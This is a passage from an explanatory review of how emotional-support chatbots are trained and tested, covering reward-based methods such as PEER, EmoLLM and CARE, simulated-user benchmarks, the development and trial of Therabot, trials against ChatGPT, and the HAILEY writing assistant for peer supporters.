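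A large lead on the Sentient Benchmark may also mean little to human readers. Huang and colleagues asked 15 people with psychology-related backgrounds to choose the best of three unlabelled replies, one each from RLVER, MICA and a new model of their own. The raters chose RLVER's reply 24.6% of the time and MICA's 23.9%, although MICA had beaten RLVER by 18 to 32 points on the benchmark. MICA's advantage may appear only over a whole conversation, which the raters did not see.

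### Whether this makes human dialogues unnecessary

Wang, Ma and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B, a model with no special training in emotional support, so that any improvement would come from the rewards. But like other language models, it had already learned from human text in pretraining. Their results show that a pretrained model can improve at emotional support without imitating a collection of support conversations. The experiment can't show that rewards work better than imitation, because the main comparison has no version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on human support dialogues.

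The closest later comparison is *PEER*, in which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that can also read images, on 6,047 human and synthetic dialogues from public collections, including ESConv and ExTES. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The model had to analyse the conversation, infer the seeker's emotion and choose a strategy before it replied.

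A second model, the reward model, scored each attempt. It gave 0.5 points for each correct reasoning step, another 0.5 if the reply was at least as good as the one in the dataset, and 1 point if no part was missing. It was trained on 4,904 dialogues in which people had marked reasoning steps as right or wrong and compared pairs of replies.

The researchers noticed that the rewards made replies more repetitive. They therefore divided each reward by

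(1 + τ s₁)(1 + τ s₂)

where s₁ is the reply's similarity to the conversation so far and s₂ its similarity to the model's other attempts. The factor τ is close to 0 for short replies and 1 for long ones, so the model can still write "hello" without a penalty. A long reply with both similarities at 0.5 would keep only 44% of its reward.

The table shows results on the Sentient Benchmark, with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 as users, and on ESC-Eval, another test with simulated seekers.

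| Version of Qwen3-VL-8B | Sentient Benchmark | Conversations ending below 10 | ESC-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.5 | 16.5% | 84.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 26.0 | 47.5% | 74.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then rewards | 73.5 | 13.5% | 86.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then rewards with the repetition penalty | 85.1 | 4.5% | 88.9 |

Fine-tuning a capable model to imitate examples made it much worse, and training with rewards at first did little more than reverse the decline. Yet fine-tuning raised BLEU-2, which measures word overlap with the original replies, from 2.1 to 8.0. Word-overlap scores were misleading in the same way in the comparison of BlenderBot and DeepSeek-R1.

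This is some of the strongest evidence against fine-tuning a good model on existing support dialogues, but it doesn't isolate the effect of human replies, because the training data included synthetic conversations and the fine-tuned model also had to learn the three reasoning steps. No version was trained with rewards alone, so the results don't show whether fine-tuning first helped.

PEER's reward comes from human labels rather than a simulated user's score, so its Sentient Benchmark result is less circular than RLVER's. But its reward model matched the annotators' verdict on 62% of reply pairs, with four possible verdicts, and caught only 30% of the wrong inferences about emotion. The final model also scored lower on safety in ESC-Eval than the untrained one, at 91.6 against 98.8.

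### Rewards based on later turns

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *EmoLLM* and found much smaller differences. They tested versions of Qwen3-8B in 100 scenarios based on EmpatheticDialogues, with one language model as the user and another as the judge. One version used RLFF-ESC, a 2025 method that simulates how the conversation might continue after a reply and bases the reward on the outcome. Another used PERM, which trains on feedback about how empathetic and helpful replies are.

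Their own method, EmoLLM, also has the model take the user's role after each reply and predict how the user's needs and emotions will change. A judge then scores whether the predicted change is plausible and fits the strategy behind the reply.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Conversations resolved | User's final emotion (1–5) | Empathic appropriateness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.7% | 4.58 | 3.84 |
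| Supervised fine-tuning | 87.3% | 4.39 | 4.07 |
| RLFF-ESC | 90.8% | 4.71 | 4.02 |
| RLVER | 91.1% | 4.74 | 4.10 |
| PERM | 91.8% | 4.79 | 4.28 |
| EmoLLM | 92.1% | 4.86 | 4.92 |

RLVER resolved about four more conversations in 100 than supervised fine-tuning, and the two were almost equal on empathic appropriateness. The untrained model already resolved nearly 89%, which left little room for improvement. Zhang, Li and colleagues don't state who wrote the replies used for fine-tuning, so this comparison doesn't show how useful human replies are for training either.

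They also ranked conversations from three of the versions themselves, without knowing which was which. Across 25 of these scenarios, the average rank (1 is best) was 2.52 for the untrained model, 2.01 for the fine-tuned one and 1.47 for EmoLLM. The human readers preferred the fine-tuned model to the untrained one, although it had resolved slightly fewer conversations with simulated users. The check was small and informal, but it suggests that simulated users may underrate models trained by imitation.

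Looking further ahead improved results up to three steps, and the gains diminished after that. In theory, if rewards are discounted by a factor γ per turn and never exceed R in size, ignoring everything after n turns changes a reply's estimated value by at most γⁿR / (1 − γ). This bound shrinks as n grows, but each predicted turn builds on the errors of the one before.

Before reinforcement learning, EmoLLM trained on human conversations from ESConv, with added notes on emotions, and then on examples written by GPT-5-mini. Without either step, it still resolved 90.2% of the conversations, compared with 92.1% with both.

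### Criteria learned from human preferences

The methods so far apply much the same criteria at every turn. Huang and colleagues point out that a person may need reassurance first, then understanding and later practical guidance. Their method, CARE, writes a new set of criteria for each turn under three headings: understanding the person's situation, acknowledging their feelings and helping them move forward. It also gives each heading a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The reward is

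r = Σ w s

where w is a heading's weight and s is the reply's average score on the criteria under it. For a user facing a possible break-up, CARE set the weights at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. With invented scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, a reply would earn 0.32 + 0.21 + 0.05 = 0.58.

CARE uses human data in two ways. First, a language model wrote about 1,500 example sets of criteria from ESConv and a second collection, MINT, guided by the original replies and their strategy labels. The model that writes CARE's criteria learned from these examples. Second, people compared 2,800 pairs of replies that language models had written for conversations with human users. The criteria-writing model then earned a higher reward when its criteria favoured the replies people preferred.

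Huang and colleagues tested the criteria on 166 other pairs.

| Training of the criteria writer | Criteria favoured the preferred reply | Tie | Criteria favoured the other reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 13.8% | 36.8% |
| Example criteria only | 47.6% | 24.1% | 28.3% |
| Human preferences only | 53.3% | 18.7% | 28.0% |
| Both | 59.4% | 11.5% | 29.1% |

Training on examples from existing dialogues reduced the errors but mostly produced more ties. The simulated user's preferences helped more, and combining the two gave the most correct choices. After training on the examples alone, CARE gave the most weight to understanding the situation throughout the conversation, but with the preferences added, it gave the most weight to acknowledging feelings until about the eighth turn.

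Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B using CARE's reward in RLVER's training process, and it scored between 91 and 99 on the Sentient Benchmark, depending on the judge. This was the third model in the blind human comparison, where people chose its reply 51.5% of the time. It also beat RLVER on the other two benchmarks with all three judges, so its gains carried over better to other tests. The size of the gains is less certain, because it scored 95.8 on EMPA with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge and 38.4 with GPT-5.5. A smaller DeepSeek model had supplied the scores during training. Huang and colleagues did not include a version trained only to imitate human support conversations.

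### Written skills drawn from human conversations

*ESC-Skills* (Zhu, Dou and colleagues, 2026) used human conversations without changing a model's weights. Claude Opus read 910 ESConv conversations and 196 unsuccessful ones from a companion collection. For each exchange, it noted the seeker's state, the supporter's action and what changed afterwards. It found 9,697 clear improvements and 484 clear setbacks. It then wrote 27 skills based on recurring patterns. Each skill is a short guide to when to use an approach, what to do and what to avoid. A chatbot loads the relevant guides during a conversation.

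The first set of skills lowered Qwen3.6-Plus's average score on the Sentient Benchmark from 66.4 to 61.1. Zhu and colleagues think some of these skills were too rigid for a conversation in which the seeker's mood keeps changing. Skills that people wrote from counselling principles also lowered the average, to 62.2.

The researchers then tried the skills on RLVER's 500 simulated users. Claude Opus analysed the failures, revised some skills and proposed new ones. To be kept, most changes had to raise the average score with 15 difficult users. With the final 34 skills, Qwen3.6-Plus's score rose to 72.1, and 31 of 100 conversations reached a score of 100, up from 13. The researchers selected and tested the skills with the same kind of simulated users, so the circularity objection applies here too.

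Three human annotators rated replies at 100 points in ESConv conversations and saw a smaller benefit. Their overall rating of Qwen3.6-Plus rose from 4.11 to 4.22 out of 5. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 gained more, rising from 3.47 to 3.91. On the Sentient Benchmark, the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 barely improved, from 61.2 to 61.8. Guidance drawn from human supporters, like fine-tuning on their replies, seems to help weaker models most.

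## Trials and case histories with people seeking help

Simulated users and hired raters are substitutes for people who want help. A few teams have tested their systems with people who had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or with volunteers who support others online. Each of these trials compares whole systems, which differ in many ways besides their training data. The history of the chatbot Therabot gives more direct evidence about the data, because its developers at Dartmouth College twice replaced the training conversations after seeing what the model had learned.

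### Therabot's first two datasets

Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist, and Michael Heinz, a psychiatrist, began work on Therabot in 2019. In *Generative AI Chatbot Delivers Great Results for Mental Health*, an interview on the podcast Depresh Mode, Jacobson says they started with conversations from peer-support forums. They needed a lot of text, and earlier research had linked such forums to better mental health, for example among cancer survivors.

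The researchers told this version that they felt depressed and asked what to do. It replied that it wasn't sure it wanted to get out of bed and added, "I just want my life to be over," according to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI*, a reprinted New York Times report. Jacobson, paraphrasing from memory, describes a very similar reply.

The fault could lie in the forum supporters' replies or in how Jacobson's team used the threads, and he doesn't explain whether the team trained only on supporters' replies. People often answer a post about depression by describing their own depression, so a model that learns to continue such a thread may continue it as another sufferer.

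The team next tried transcripts of psychotherapy training videos. The new version answered the same question with "Mm hmm, go on." Within about five exchanges it usually blamed the user's problems on a parent, although nobody had mentioned one. The researchers judged about one in ten of its replies to be both personalised and acceptable.

Again, the problem may be partly that the data didn't suit the task. A therapist murmurs "mm-hm" to show attention while a client is talking, and a transcript records each murmur as a separate reply, but "mm-hm" is useless as a typed answer to a direct question. The two versions failed in different ways, and each version's failures resembled its training data, which is good anecdotal evidence that the models were imitating that data.

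### Dialogues written for a chatbot

The team then wrote its own conversations. Experts invented a patient's situation and wrote the reply they wanted Therabot to give, and a second expert reviewed each dialogue before it entered the training data. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* describes these dialogues as simulated sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. By Jacobson's count, more than 100 people have spent over 100,000 hours on this work.

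About six months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the team rated nine in ten replies as personalised and consistent with evidence-based treatment. Jacobson called the remaining tenth "weird" in The Daily Beast's *The strange nervous rise of the therapist chatbot*.

People wrote all of the new dialogues, so the case is evidence against training on conversations found elsewhere, but not against human authorship. The new writers were experts, wrote specifically for a chatbot and had their work checked, so it isn't clear which change helped most. Writing for a chatbot may have mattered as much as expertise. Jacobson found that users would not accept long questioning before they got any help, whereas a psychologist might interview a patient for three to six hours before starting treatment. Even excellent recordings of such interviews would have taught Therabot to question users for too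 long before helping them.

The improvement from one in ten to nine in ten also wasn't a controlled comparison. Jacobson gives no sample sizes, and language models improved a lot over those years. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a scoping review, lists Falcon-7B and LLaMA 2-70B as Therabot's models. Both came out in 2023, so the version that scored nine in ten in 2022 must have used an older model.

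Both models had also learned from general internet text before Dartmouth adapted them. Heinz told Valley News (2026) that his team trained its own model from scratch, but the trial paper, quoted in The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, describes a model "fine-tuned on expert-curated mental health dialogues". The expert dialogues shaped how Therabot behaves, but it gained much of its language ability from the general text.

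### The 2025 trial

Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues published a randomised trial of Therabot in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. They recruited 210 US adults through online advertisements. All had significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one. The researchers gave 106 access to Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. For four weeks the app prompted users daily to chat, and for the next four they could use it without prompts.

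These results come from The Mental Elf, a website where researchers review mental health studies. Depression scores range from 0 to 27, and effect sizes are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Change in depression score, Therabot | −6.13 | −7.93 |
| Change in depression score, waiting list | −2.63 | −4.22 |
| Therabot's advantage on anxiety (effect size) | 0.84 | 0.79 |
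| Therabot's advantage on weight concerns (effect size) | 0.82 | 0.63 |

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports that Therabot users' symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety, and their concerns about weight and body image fell by 19%. These widely quoted figures describe the users' total improvement, without subtracting the improvement among people on the waiting list. After eight weeks, depression scores in the waiting-list group had fallen about half as much as those in the Therabot group.

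The remaining difference is substantial, and the anxiety result is unusual for this kind of software. The meta-analysis *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* found an average effect of 0.40 on depression across ten studies and almost none on anxiety across eight.

Users engaged with Therabot far more than Jacobson had expected, averaging about six hours and 260 messages each. They rated their bond with it about as highly as outpatients rate their bond with a therapist. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, a summary from the developers' own Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, reports that staff had to step in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts. Staff also corrected Therabot 13 times for inappropriate replies, such as giving medical advice, or roughly once for every 2,000 messages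 from users.

The Star reports that a person reviewed Therabot's messages before users saw them, but The Mental Elf, drawing on the trial paper, reports that staff checked them afterwards and contacted the user if a message needed correcting. Jacobson also describes near-real-time monitoring, and he read almost every message during the first half of the trial. The results therefore apply to a closely supervised chatbot. Without that supervision, some of the 13 bad replies might have done harm.

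The trial can't show that expert-written dialogues are better than forum posts or transcripts, because no participant used the earlier versions. It also can't show that specialised training was necessary, because the comparison group was on a waiting list. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center who was not involved in the trial, told the New York Times that chatting with ChatGPT or even playing Tetris might have had similar effects. Jacobson defended the comparison as reasonable because most people with these conditions get no treatment.

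Participants knew whether they had the chatbot, and about 27% were already receiving other treatment. Volunteers may have been unusually open to AI, and about 60% had a university degree.

Therabot's developers have a commercial interest in it. According to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), Jacobson and Heinz co-founded a company, Therabot Labs, to bring it into use, and several more trials are finishing or about to start. In August 2026, Valley News reported that Therabot was still available only in research studies.

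Heinz also told the newspaper that his team had never trained Therabot on participants' conversations. Doing so would require every participant's consent, and removing names wouldn't reliably hide who they were. Even a team with thousands of messages from real users may therefore have to keep writing its own training data.

### Trials against ChatGPT

Unlike the Therabot trial, *Exploring the Effectiveness of a Psychological Counseling Domain-Specific Chatbot (Nancy)* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared a counselling chatbot with another chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned 501 Mandarin-speaking adults with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety to one of four groups for 28 days. One group used Nancy, which is built on a specialised counselling model called PsyLLM, and another used ChatGPT. A third read an e-book about mental health, and the fourth was put on a waiting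 list.

| Nancy compared with | Extra fall in depression score (0–27) | Extra fall in anxiety score (0–21) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| E-book | 5.81 | 3.35 |
| Waiting list | 2.95 | 1.90 |

Nancy did better than all three alternatives, and its advantage over ChatGPT on depression was a moderate 0.44 standard deviations. Yet users scored the two chatbots almost the same on perceived empathy, with 35.5 for Nancy and 34.9 for ChatGPT. If both results are right, two chatbots can seem equally empathetic but differ in how much they help, and empathy ratings alone would not show the difference.

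Subtracting the rows in the table implies that people who read the e-book ended up with depression scores almost 3 points worse than people who waited. A book about mental health seems unlikely to have that effect, so something besides the treatments may have affected the groups. By the same subtraction, people who used ChatGPT ended up less than one point better than those who waited.

Nancy's advantage may not be due to human support conversations either. *Beyond Empathy* (2025) presents a counselling model, also called PsyLLM, that was trained on dialogues generated by an automated pipeline. If Nancy runs on that model, the trial is evidence for synthetic counselling data over general training. Nancy and ChatGPT also use different underlying models, so the training dialogues may not explain the gap at all.

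A smaller trial found no such advantage. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) gave 44 people a therapy app called ChatMind for three weeks, asked 60 to talk to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and gave 43 nothing. Compared with the third group, depression scores fell by 0.47 standard deviations for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. The two chatbot groups' scores differed by only about 0.2 points on the same 27-point scale.

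ChatMind's developers adapted a general model with instructions and a structured session format, so this trial tested those additions, not training on dialogues. It was probably also too small to rule out an advantage like Nancy's. In the ChatMind group, 39% completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group, so the structure may have discouraged some people.

Neither trial included human supporters. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), whose title is its main finding, reports experiments in which people chatted live with either a human listener or a general AI chatbot. The human listeners averaged about 15 words per turn and the chatbot 57. Listeners in EmpatheticDialogues wrote messages about as short as the human listeners' here, so short messages may be normal for live chat rather than peculiar to that dataset.

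### Suggesting edits to human supporters

Peer-support data can also help the supporters. In *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested a writing assistant called HAILEY. It is based on PARTNER, the editor that learned to restore deleted empathetic sentences to TalkLife replies. HAILEY reads a seeker's post and the supporter's draft, then suggests sentences to insert or substitute. For a post about stress at work, it might suggest replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!" The supporter can accept, reword or ignore the suggestion.

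The researchers recruited 300 TalkLife users and randomly gave 139 access to HAILEY. Everyone received brief training in empathy, then replied to ten real posts, none about suicide or self-harm. Other TalkLife users compared replies from the two groups, and a classifier scored each reply for expressed empathy from 0 to 6.

| Supporters | Empathy score without HAILEY | Empathy score with HAILEY | Raters preferred reply written with HAILEY | Raters preferred reply written without it |
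|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | 1.48 | 1.77 | 46.9% | 37.4% |
| The 91 who found writing replies hard | 1.25 | 1.74 | 49.1% | 36.0% |
| The rest | 1.60 | 1.79 | 44.6% | 41.5% |

The raters' preferences are better evidence than the empathy scores, because PARTNER was rewarded during training for raising a similar score. By both measures, HAILEY most helped supporters who struggled. With it, their empathy scores were 39% higher, compared with 12% higher for the others, and almost matched those of supporters who found the task easy.

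That comparison has a weakness, because the researchers asked about difficulty only after the writing task, when HAILEY could already have made it feel easier for some participants. A sounder comparison uses the 95 people who reported beforehand that they had no experience of peer support. Their scores were 34% higher with HAILEY, compared with 13% higher for experienced supporters. Sharma and colleagues did both analyses after the trial, and neither was the trial's main test.

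Even without HAILEY, supporters averaged 1.48, compared with 1.11 for the replies that the same posts had originally received on TalkLife. That difference is larger than the improvement HAILEY added. The volunteers may have cared more than most users about supporting others, and the brief training probably helped. If someone prepares them and asks for empathy, forum members seem able to write better than their collected replies suggest.

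HAILEY and the first version of Therabot both learned from peer-support conversations. Therabot learned to continue the conversations and reproduced the despair in them. HAILEY learned which sentences make a weak reply more empathetic, and other forum users tended to prefer the revised replies. The systems differ too much for a strict comparison, but HAILEY shows that flawed human replies can be useful when a model learns to improve them instead of copying them.

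For safety reasons, the researchers did not send the replies to the people who wrote the posts, so the trial can't show whether HAILEY's suggestions would have comforted them. Participants flagged 2.9% of the suggestions as inappropriate or unsafe, mostly because they were irrelevant. One supporter complained that HAILEY "would consistently assume I've been through the same thing", probably because it was trained on conversations in which forum members share their own experiences. A supporter could delete such a sentence before replying, but a chatbot trained on the same conversations might have sent it.
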